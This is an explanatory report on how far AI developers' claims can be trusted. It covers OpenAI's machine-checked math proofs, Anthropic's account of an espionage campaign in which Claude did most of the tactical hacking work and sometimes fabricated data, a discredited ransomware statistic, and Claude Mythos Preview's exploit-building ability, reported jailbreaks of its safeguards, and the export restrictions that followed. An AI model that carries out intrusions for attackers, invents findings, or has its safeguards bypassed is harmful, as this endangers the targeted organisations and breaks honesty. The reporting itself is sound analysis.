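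Lean will accept that sentence as a statement, but no proof of it can pass. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If an author accidentally limited the statement to n = 4, a case Fermat proved himself, a correct proof would pass, and a careless reader might think Lean had confirmed the whole theorem.

The two statements are much harder to compare for some results than for others. One of the October papers proved that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues noted that the Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, leaving little room for a mistake. By contrast, a machine-checked classification of the finite simple groups, from the company Axiom, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone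 who claimed to have carefully checked all the hardest ones.

Xena found that OpenAI's Lean code left out the paper's main theorem for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but anyone who took "comes with Lean code" to mean "a computer has checked the main result" would have been wrong about one time in eight.

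Someone also has to run the code, which can be difficult. Xena's author needed a machine with 96 processor cores to run Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. An author can add an unproved assumption as an axiom, so a reader should list the axioms that a proof uses. The kernel can also have faults, and Lean's developers fixed one in 2026. Xena's author expected OpenAI's proofs to pass these checks, but said in November that nobody had yet done them systematically for many of the papers.

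A Lean check also doesn't show who found a proof, how much help they had or how many attempts failed. The solutions in Weil's deleted post were correct, so they could have passed one. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's work for only ten of the October results. Readers have to trust OpenAI about how the model produced the rest, although it is hard to think of another source for so many new theorems at once.

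### How far trust recovered

Mathematicians seem to have regained more confidence in OpenAI's results than in OpenAI itself. Ten days after the October release, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that reactions ranged from excitement to frustration, but that AI had clearly become "remarkably good at proving theorems". Litt had called the unit distance disproof the first result produced autonomously by an AI "that I find exciting in itself", according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026).

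OpenAI invited Litt and the other eight mathematicians to examine the proof, so they are not a representative sample. But they could examine the argument directly, and they put their names to a version of it. Gowers said he lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail, but he could rely on colleagues who had that background, which is a much better reason for confidence than a press release.

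The complaints have shifted from whether the proofs are right to how OpenAI behaves, which a Lean proof can't settle. In August, Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reported accusations about the company's latest papers. The mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio said OpenAI "should be held to the same academic standards that we are". OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of its results and would make small updates.

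An independent group of professional mathematicians also protested against the October release. They called it a display of power, said nobody had asked for the work and urged colleagues to stop cooperating with OpenAI. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, reposted their statement, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). He didn't necessarily agree with all of it.

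The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports that Tao had already warned of "proof indigestion", in which AI can produce and verify proofs faster than people can understand them. Tao considers a solution finished when someone can give a talk about it and answer questions. Nine prominent people did that kind of work for one proof in May. There are too few mathematicians to do it quickly for 722 manuscripts, so Lean may be the only thorough check on many of them for some time.

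### Why danger has no equivalent proof

In its May announcement, OpenAI called mathematics a particularly clear test of reasoning because the problems are precise and people can check the proofs. Dangerous-capability evaluations usually have neither advantage. Lean could not check the claim that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, because its truth depends on the novice, the equipment and the time available. Researchers can run a trial with volunteers and safe substitute tasks, but they get an estimate with a margin of error, and they still have to argue that the tasks resemble the real ones.

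Mathematicians can also publish a whole proof, but a tester who published working weapon instructions produced by a model would give them to attackers. Software flaws are a partial exception, since a program's owner can privately test whether an attack works. Everyone else may have to wait until the owner fixes the flaw to see the details.

A claim that a model is not dangerous is even harder to establish, because the model may have failed only because the testing budget was small. Likewise, the October release doesn't show that OpenAI's model can't solve the roughly 3,600 problems it tried without reported progress. The average published result used computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The zeta function result did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues inferred from this that it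 had needed far more computing power.

A dangerous-capability score is more like o3's score on FrontierMath than a Lean proof. The questions are often secret, the developer may have run or paid for the test, and the result depends on the tools and computing budget the model is given. Mathematicians who distrusted OpenAI after FrontierMath could still check the unit distance proof themselves, but an official who distrusts a dangerous-capability test has to find another tester with access to the model.

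## Anthropic's 2025 report of an espionage campaign run with AI

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic said that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. Another tester would not have settled doubts about this warning, because it concerned an event rather than a test. The evidence was in Anthropic's own usage records and in the networks of victims it did not name.

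### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's 13-page report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), says the company detected the campaign in mid-September and investigated for ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified some of the organisations affected and contacted the authorities. The targets included large technology companies, banks and other financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of break-ins. If that means five, the attackers succeeded against about one target in six.

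People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

Some news reports got the outcome wrong, either overstating or understating the hackers' success. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* began by saying that the hackers had breached at least 30 organisations, while heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* said that Anthropic had reported preventing the attack.

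Anthropic's post originally said that Claude had made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak of the attack. A day later Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second", so the first figure was too high by a factor of perhaps a thousand. Anthropic had argued that this speed proved the model was working autonomously. Several requests a second is still too fast for a person but not for an ordinary script, so speed alone can't show that an AI was making the decisions. Anthropic had other evidence of autonomy, since Claude had taken in far more data than it wrote, which suggests that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a human user.

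In the full report, Anthropic also acknowledged that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", offering the attackers login details that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check everything Claude claimed, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. In its shorter post for general readers, Anthropic says only that such errors happened "occasionally". Neither version gives an error rate.

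### What the 80 to 90% covers

Anthropic wrote in its full report that Claude did 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work, but in its post that Claude performed 80 to 90% of "the campaign", which is a bigger claim. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the hardest part was building the software framework that directed Claude, and that people had done it. If building the framework took as much work as all the tactical operations together, Claude's share of the whole campaign would have been 40 to 45%.

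It is also unclear what Anthropic counted. It said it had analysed the speed, number and pattern of requests, but did not publish the calculation. The full report gives times for two examples. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. The operator's share of the time in these examples is between about 1% and 14%, mostly below the 10 to 20% that Anthropic estimated overall.

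Klein's description of the campaign was more modest than the headline. He said it was the most autonomous misuse Anthropic had seen, but "not fully automatic or fully agentic". He also said Claude waited for a person to review its results before moving to the next stage. He estimated that the same work would otherwise have needed a team of about ten people.

### The critics and the replies

Many critics complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. As the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains, these are hard evidence that defenders can use to look for signs of the same attack, and investigators usually publish them. Without them, a company couldn't search its network for the hackers, and outside researchers couldn't compare the campaign with known groups' campaigns. Kevin Beaumont, a British security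 researcher, wrote that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections" and that the report contained nothing defenders could act on.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research laboratories and other organisations that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to release them to the general public. Sharing them privately would have helped the recipients protect themselves, but it gave sceptics without access no evidence, and they now had to trust Anthropic about the indicators as well.

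Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but asked which tasks AI had accelerated and which the hackers could have done with standard tools. She also asked how often people had stepped in and how reliable Claude's output was. Her objection is more fundamental than the one about missing indicators, because hackers automated parts of their work long before language models. Anthropic said that the group relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source tools. It claimed that the use of an AI to choose and combine them was new, but outsiders couldn't inspect that part.

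Anthropic's grounds for blaming China were also hard to assess. Klein cited overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, targets that suited China's Ministry of State Security, and hackers who kept office hours and took weekends off. He said he could not reveal everything. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that state hackers with access to private models would use an American one whose owner was likely to catch them. She suggested that they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. The hackers may also just have found that Claude did the job better.

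Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. The security researcher Daniel Card called the announcement "a marketing stunt", heise reported. There is some basis for this, since Anthropic sells Claude and used the report to advise security teams to adopt AI and to call Claude's abilities "crucial for cyber defense". The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reported that Yann LeCun, then still at Meta, told the Democratic senator Chris Murphy, who had commented on the incident, that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic wanted rules that would favour it over its competitors. Meta was one of those competitors, so LeCun's comment calls for the same caution as Anthropic's report. Anthropic's possible motives are a reason to look for evidence, but they don't show that the campaign didn't happen.

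There were also reasons to find the account plausible. Earlier in 2025, researchers at New York University had built a similar framework that used ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. An AI tool from the start-up XBOW had topped rankings of people who find software flaws for rewards. CSIS, a Washington think tank, later called the disclosure "a genuinely significant development" in *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. It counted the campaign among the first confirmed cases of its kind, though it wrote that the AI had "reportedly" done most of the tasks.

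### A ransomware paper with a similar number

Another warning about AI and hacking was discredited in the same period. In *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven*, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) presented what they called "hard data and real-world evidence". Two of the team worked on cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a business school, and two worked for the security company Safe Security. They reported that "AI-enabled" groups were behind 2,272 of 2,811 ransomware attacks in 2024, or 80.83%.

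The 2,272 is the number of attacks by eight criminal groups. Siegel and colleagues labelled each group as a user of AI and then counted all of its attacks, without showing that AI had played a part in any of them. One of the eight was Akira, with 314 attacks. The source they cited for Akira was a web page warning that the group was poised to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, a year after the attacks they were counting.

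The total also looks wrong. A later table lists the 2024 attacks by the "top 10" ransomware groups associated with AI, and they add up to exactly 2,811, so the total seems to leave out every other ransomware group. If so, the 80% compares eight selected groups with ten selected groups and doesn't measure how common AI is in ransomware.

At least one group on the list, FunkSec, did use AI. According to CSIS, the group openly acknowledged using it to write parts of its code. FunkSec accounted for 74 of the 2,811 attacks (2.6%), and even in those cases, writing software with AI's help is not the same as having AI run the attack.

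The figure circulated for months. In September 2025, Sivesind wrote on a security news site, in *When Ransomware Meets AI* (2025), that AI had "powered" the attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reports specialists' criticism of the paper. Beaumont, who monitored many of the groups, called it "absolutely ridiculous" and said the claim about them was untrue. Marcus Hutchins, another security expert, said he had laughed at the title and then even harder at the methodology.

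MIT Sloan took the paper down and said it was updating it. Michael Siegel, the lead author, replied that its main points were that the use of AI in ransomware was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare. This is a reasonable position, but if he still needs a way to measure AI's role, he can't already know that it drives 80% of attacks. MIT Sloan also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

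### Why the two warnings looked alike

Someone who saw only the headlines had little reason to trust one warning more than the other. Both came from respected institutions and cited a figure of about 80% to argue that AI now carried out attacks with little human help. A company with something to sell was involved in each, and Beaumont criticized both.

A close reader could have found differences between Anthropic's report and the work of Siegel and colleagues. Anthropic had observed what particular accounts did, reported that Claude often got things wrong, and dated and explained its correction. Siegel and colleagues had inferred the use of AI from the groups' names.

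The ransomware paper's warning was unsound, but it was easier to check than Anthropic's, because anyone could add up the paper's numbers while Anthropic's records were private. A reader who trusted the warning that came with more data would have chosen the wrong one. Specialists could check the ransomware paper against their own knowledge of ransomware groups, but they had little to compare with Anthropic's account, so they mostly criticized it for what it left out.

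### What governments saw in 2026

Later cases made Anthropic's account more believable, although most involved more human direction. CSIS considered a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 more typical. In that breach, one capable person directed every stage but used Claude Code and ChatGPT to work much faster and on a larger scale than they could have alone.

CSIS also cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89% from 2024 to 2025. Like the ransomware paper's number, this figure is based on whether the attackers use AI, and they may not have used it in every attack. The figure could rise because known groups started using AI for minor tasks. CSIS warned that most of the attacks relied on existing methods.

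Official warnings became more urgent in 2026, after Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had much stronger hacking abilities. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said AI would transform cyberattacks and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported on 22 September that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that experts had still not seen exploitation of flaws increase in step with their discovery.

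Three weeks later, the NCSC said the rise had begun. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), three of its staff reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. They said attackers had targeted organisations in several sectors with ready-made software that directs AI agents and was originally designed for authorised security testing. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, adds that one such program was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission.

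The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses was "new or novel" and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Attackers had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. The agents also generated a lot of conspicuous activity on a network, so defenders could detect them easily, at least for now.

*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported similar observations from CrowdStrike, which was following dozens of groups that increasingly left decisions to AI agents. In one attack, on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the hackers named a target and gave only rudimentary instructions, and within 90 minutes the agent had found a way in. Many groups got by with older, freely available models whose safeguards were easy to overcome.

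These reports support Anthropic's prediction that other attackers would adopt the same methods, but they can't confirm its 80 to 90% figure or that the Chinese state was responsible. They also support part of Beaumont's criticism, because existing defences could stop the 2026 attacks, which still exploited familiar weaknesses. Anthropic had told security teams to assume that "a fundamental change has occurred". That was about right for attackers' costs and speed, but the NCSC mostly advised defenders to do the basics properly.

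The size of the rise remains uncertain. Neither Martin nor Johnson gives a number, and security companies disagree about how heavy the load is. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients*, reported on 1 December that some firms lacked capacity for new customers and blamed AI, but that others did not share this view.

In December the NCSC published another post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), about a week after it had described the current attacks as familiar. The two messages are compatible, since the first was about what attackers had done with cheap tools and the second was about the progress of the most advanced models. An official who read only the titles could easily think the agency had changed its mind.

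## Claude Mythos Preview: a warning tested by outsiders and acted on by governments

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the general public because of what it could do to other people's software. Outsiders had much more to check than they did with the company's espionage report five months earlier. By mid-June a British government institute, a research group and the lead developer of a widely used program had published evidence about the model. In June the US government also barred foreigners from using two successor models, but did not publish its reasons.

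### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), claimed that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon and wanted to give defenders a head start. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations, with up to $100 million of free use. It planned to build better filters against dangerous requests before selling models of this class widely.

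Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills. A flaw is a mistake in the code, and many flaws do little harm in practice. An exploit is a working attack that uses a flaw, for instance to take control of a computer. Anthropic claimed a leap in both skills, but its evidence was much stronger for exploiting flaws than for finding them.

That evidence came from *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had made several hundred attempts to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine and had succeeded twice. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when the team repeated the experiment. Firefox's developers had already fixed these flaws, and the attacks worked on the engine alone, so they posed no immediate threat to Firefox users.

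The team also ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash each time from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control of the program). Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and one at level 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels, a little over twice as many, and a handful at levels 3 and 4. It also took complete control ten times, which Opus 4.6 never did. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues later confirmed in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026) that the ability to build complete attacks had worried them most and was a primary reason for the restricted release.

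Anthropic then had the model look for flaws that nobody knew about. Unlike SWE-bench Verified, this search had no answers that could have leaked. It turned up a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker remotely crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic found this bug and several dozen others in a thousand runs, which cost less than $20,000 in total.

Outsiders could check very little of this in April. Software makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, and Anthropic withheld details of the rest to avoid helping attackers. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they published hashes of some findings. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and changing the document changes the code. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw, so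 that anyone could recompute the code and confirm that the company already had the document in April. But the hashes can't show that the flaws are serious or that thousands more exist.

Anthropic relied mostly on the model's own severity ratings for the thousands of findings. Its contractors reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model about severity in 89% of them. The standard error on that figure is only about 2 points (√(0.89 × 0.11 / 198)). A bigger problem is that the sample was not random, because Anthropic sent contractors the findings that looked most severe. Carlini and colleagues used these reviews to estimate that the remaining findings included more than a thousand critical flaws, and said that this assumed the same rate of agreement.

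### The comparison with GPT-2

In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a friend in cybersecurity who thought the announcement seemed "overhyped", partly because outsiders couldn't evaluate the model. A reader commented that OpenAI had said something similar about GPT-2.

GPT-2 was a language model that could continue a passage of text from its opening lines. In February 2019, OpenAI announced it in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The company held back the full version because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It published a much smaller model, which MIT Technology Review put at 8% of the full size.

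The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026) says OpenAI declared GPT-2 "too dangerous to release". Those words don't appear in the announcement, which was much more tentative. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It expected some researchers to be able to reproduce the model. It also listed GPT-2's faults, such as sometimes describing fires that burned under water.

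OpenAI gave only weak evidence of danger, though. It showed readers samples its staff had picked by hand and listed ways someone might misuse such text. EFF, a digital rights group, said the release strategy "could have been much better" and criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

OpenAI published larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and the full model in November 2019, when it reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. But in a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for a version about half the size, so withholding the full model no longer achieved much.

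As a warning about GPT-2 itself, this comes close to a false alarm. But the nine quiet months are weaker evidence of that than they seem, because the public didn't have the full model then. OpenAI had also said that misuse would become more likely as text generators became more reliable, which is a claim about later models.

Three people who signed the GPT-2 announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped found Anthropic. It's reasonable to count that false alarm against them, but it's a poor guide to Mythos Preview. The 2019 argument was about whether anyone would bother to misuse a text generator, which nobody could settle by testing it. The owner of a piece of software can check whether an exploit works by running it.

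### The British tests

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* provided the first detailed outside results. The British institute had tested the model before its launch. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

Those challenges test one skill at a time, so AISI also uses ranges, simulated networks in which an attacker must link many steps. A range called The Last Ones has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Neither model finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems.

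AISI called the model "a step up" in a field that was already improving fast, but noted limits to what the ranges could show. The model started with access to a network that had no active defenders and lacked the usual security software, and it faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but could not say for sure how the model would do against a well-defended one. AISI may also have underestimated the model, because it stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, when performance was still improving.

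In May AISI tested a newer version of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

With only ten attempts each, two equally good models would show a gap as large as three against six by luck more than a third of the time. But the completions of Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely, because no model had completed it before.

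AISI also estimates the length of the longest tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how many hours a human expert would need. In February, it calculated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above that trend, but AISI couldn't tell how far above because its suite had too few hard tasks. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens.

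### Two versions and one name

By then sceptics were pointing out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests, and that OpenAI had launched it without any catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) traced part of the disagreement to some testers having used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability. The version that Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April was much stronger. A similar confusion between versions of Meta's Maverick had worked in Meta's favour.

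Many of the tests in these comparisons had also become too easy to separate the two models. Epoch AI therefore combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, including some new and harder ones, into a single index. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, a model this good at exploiting flaws would have arrived around November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

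Anthropic built one of the benchmarks that most raised Mythos Preview's rating on the index, and Epoch AI took several other scores from developers' reports. Epoch AI also had to guess how many tasks were possible. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 real flaws, it treated 65% as a perfect score because the benchmark's builders thought only 60–70% of the flaws allowed the required attack. It found that any ceiling of 50% or more gave similar results. Results on AISI's ranges, which Anthropic had no part in building, are consistent with the index. The jump in exploiting flaws looks real, though "7 months" is a rough figure.

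Epoch AI was less sure about the jump in the ability to find flaws. At 21 notable organisations, reports of high-severity and critical flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but greater spending could also explain the rise. Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million of use, and OpenAI was running its own programme. The OpenBSD search cost at most $20 a run, so $100 million would buy at least five million runs at that rate. An older model with the same budget might also have found a great many flaws.

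AISLE, a security start-up, reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This is some evidence that an older model would have found them too, although recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program. In June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that its partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, but nobody knows how many of these an older model would have missed.

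A fair comparison would give an old and a new model the same budget. The closest thing to one is an internal Anthropic test, cited by Epoch AI, in which Mythos Preview caused a crash 76.7% of the time and another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, did so 61.5% of the time. That gain is useful but modest, and it fits the doubling of minor crashes in the April results. Epoch AI thought the practical benefit might instead be fewer false reports and better judgments of severity, which save reviewers a lot of time. Mozilla, one of the partners, rated the model as highly as elite security researchers but said it had found no new kinds of flaw. Partners were using the model for free, so their praise should be discounted somewhat.

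### One flaw in curl

The best-known sceptical result came from curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of phones, cars and servers. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, accepted an offer of access to the model but never received it, so somebody else ran the scan and sent him the report. It listed five "confirmed" security flaws. Curl's security team agreed that one was a security flaw and rated it as low severity. Three were false positives about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the fifth was an ordinary bug.

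Stenberg concluded that the hype was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more problems, or more advanced ones, than earlier AI tools. But he praised the report, which clearly explained about twenty ordinary bugs, and considered modern AI tools in general far better than older code scanners.

Curl was an unusually hard place to find flaws because other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes there in less than a year. Stenberg's result also comes from only one scan of one program. More importantly, the scan looked for flaws, while Anthropic restricted the model mainly because of its skill at exploiting them. The result therefore provides little evidence about exploitation, the stronger part of Anthropic's claim.

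Many readers thought the single flaw reflected well on curl. Two or three weeks later, the project had a record twelve confirmed flaws waiting for its next release (Stenberg, 2026, *curl up 2026 summary*). The June release fixed 18, six of which AISLE had found (Paganini, 2026, *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*). In October, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) reported 22 more, including the first since 2023 that the project rated as high severity, but withheld the details until the fix was ready. Many of these flaws were probably in the code that Mythos Preview scanned in May. If so, the scan missed many flaws, and its short list of findings was little evidence of how safe the code was.

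Curl later joined a free scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects. In November the service reported 45 security flaws at once. Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team accepted five of them, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and following the advice in the last one would have created the weakness it described. Stenberg didn't know which model Anthropic had used, and curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a security flaw.

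Even so, 41 of the 45 reports described something worth fixing, though only five labelled the problem correctly. This is a reason for caution about Anthropic's count of thousands of severe flaws, because a program's maintainers may be harder to convince than contractors are. The curl results don't directly contradict that count, since Anthropic had rated 44 of the findings as low severity, and the contractors mostly saw reports rated as high severity.

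### From a bank meeting to an export ban

American officials acted without waiting for outside tests. On the day of the launch, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks in Washington, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Those summoned included the chief executives of Citigroup, Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo. Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems. The Bank of Canada held a similar meeting that Friday, and the Bank of England planned one.

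Anthropic had been talking to US officials about the model before the launch, so the officials may have seen more than the public had. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said on television that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic, however, had presented the restriction as its own choice, with its own plan for ending it.

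David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of "scare tactics" and brought up the boy who cried wolf, but still called the threat real. Quoting only the accusation would wrongly suggest that he dismissed the warning. Marcus took a similar position. He suspected exaggeration but gave Anthropic credit for restraint, and he argued that governments should oversee releases because nobody outside the company could tell justified alarm from advertising.

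Until June the US government had no formal process for testing such models before release. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to submit advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before release. A week later Anthropic launched Mythos 5 for approved organisations and Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards, for everyone. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview.

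On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for anyone who was not a US national. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic cut off all users, perhaps because it had no quick way to check their nationality.

The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) partly reconstructed them. Anthropic said that the order cited national security authorities and that officials were worried about reported jailbreaks, which are ways to bypass the models' safeguards. The company considered the weaknesses minor and common to other models. The likeliest legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department can privately inform a company by letter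 that it needs a licence. The department had often used such letters to restrict chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but never on anything like this scale.

The government eased the restrictions on 26 June by letting a selected group of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, and lifted the order on 30 June. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, summarised a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Reuters had seen. According to the letter, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on rules for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to bring the restrictions back.

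### Too little, too much or about right

The bank meeting was proportionate, although it took place before any outside test was public. Many of the executives were already in town for another event. The meeting gave the banks time to repair their systems if Anthropic was right, and would have wasted only an afternoon if the company had exaggerated. Officials can sensibly ask for that much on the word of a company they don't fully trust.

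AISI's response had the best public evidence behind it. AISI ran its own tests, published the results with their limitations, and advised organisations to install updates promptly, control access to their systems and keep good logs. This advice was sound whether or not Mythos Preview could breach a well-defended network, and it still applied to the attacks of that autumn.

Governments arguably did too little in the spring. As far as the public record shows, nothing obliged Anthropic to hold the model back or to let AISI test it. Another company with an equally capable model could have released it the same week.

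The export order looks like an over-reaction, at least on the public evidence. A jailbreak works for anyone who knows it, whatever their nationality. The Trump administration feared that Chinese or Russian military and intelligence agencies might misuse advanced models, which would explain the focus on foreigners, but the order also shut out people using the models for defence. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the European Union lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it. The think tank called the American approach volatile and argued that cutting off allies and foreign safety institutes weakened everyone's evidence.

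The government may have had better evidence than it showed, such as a jailbreak that unlocked far more than Anthropic admitted, or intelligence that a hostile state was already using one. Either might have justified an 18-day shutdown. But the reported terms for lifting the order were general promises, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic had fixed the problem that prompted it. Some observers suspected another motive, though nothing published proves or rules it out. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and the two were fighting over that label in court.

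The Commerce Department could have settled some of these doubts through CAISI, its testing centre. CAISI could have tried the jailbreak on Fable 5 and on rival models, then published how much dangerous help each model gave, while keeping the method secret. That would have tested Anthropic's claim that the weakness was minor and common to other models, which was the main factual point in dispute over the order.

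## Do past exaggerations make officials discount real danger?

In April 2026, David Sacks brought up the boy who cried wolf to complain about Anthropic's manner, but he still called the threat from Mythos Preview real. In the fable, by contrast, the villagers ignore a true alarm because the earlier ones were false. The equivalent claim about AI is that developers' past exaggerations lead officials to give a true warning less weight than it deserves, and so to do less about it.

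It is hard to show that past exaggerations make officials discount real danger, because an official who distrusted a company and did nothing might have done nothing anyway. One would have to show that the same official would probably have acted on the same evidence if the company's record had been clean. Nobody seems to have tested this on officials who deal with AI, so the evidence is indirect.

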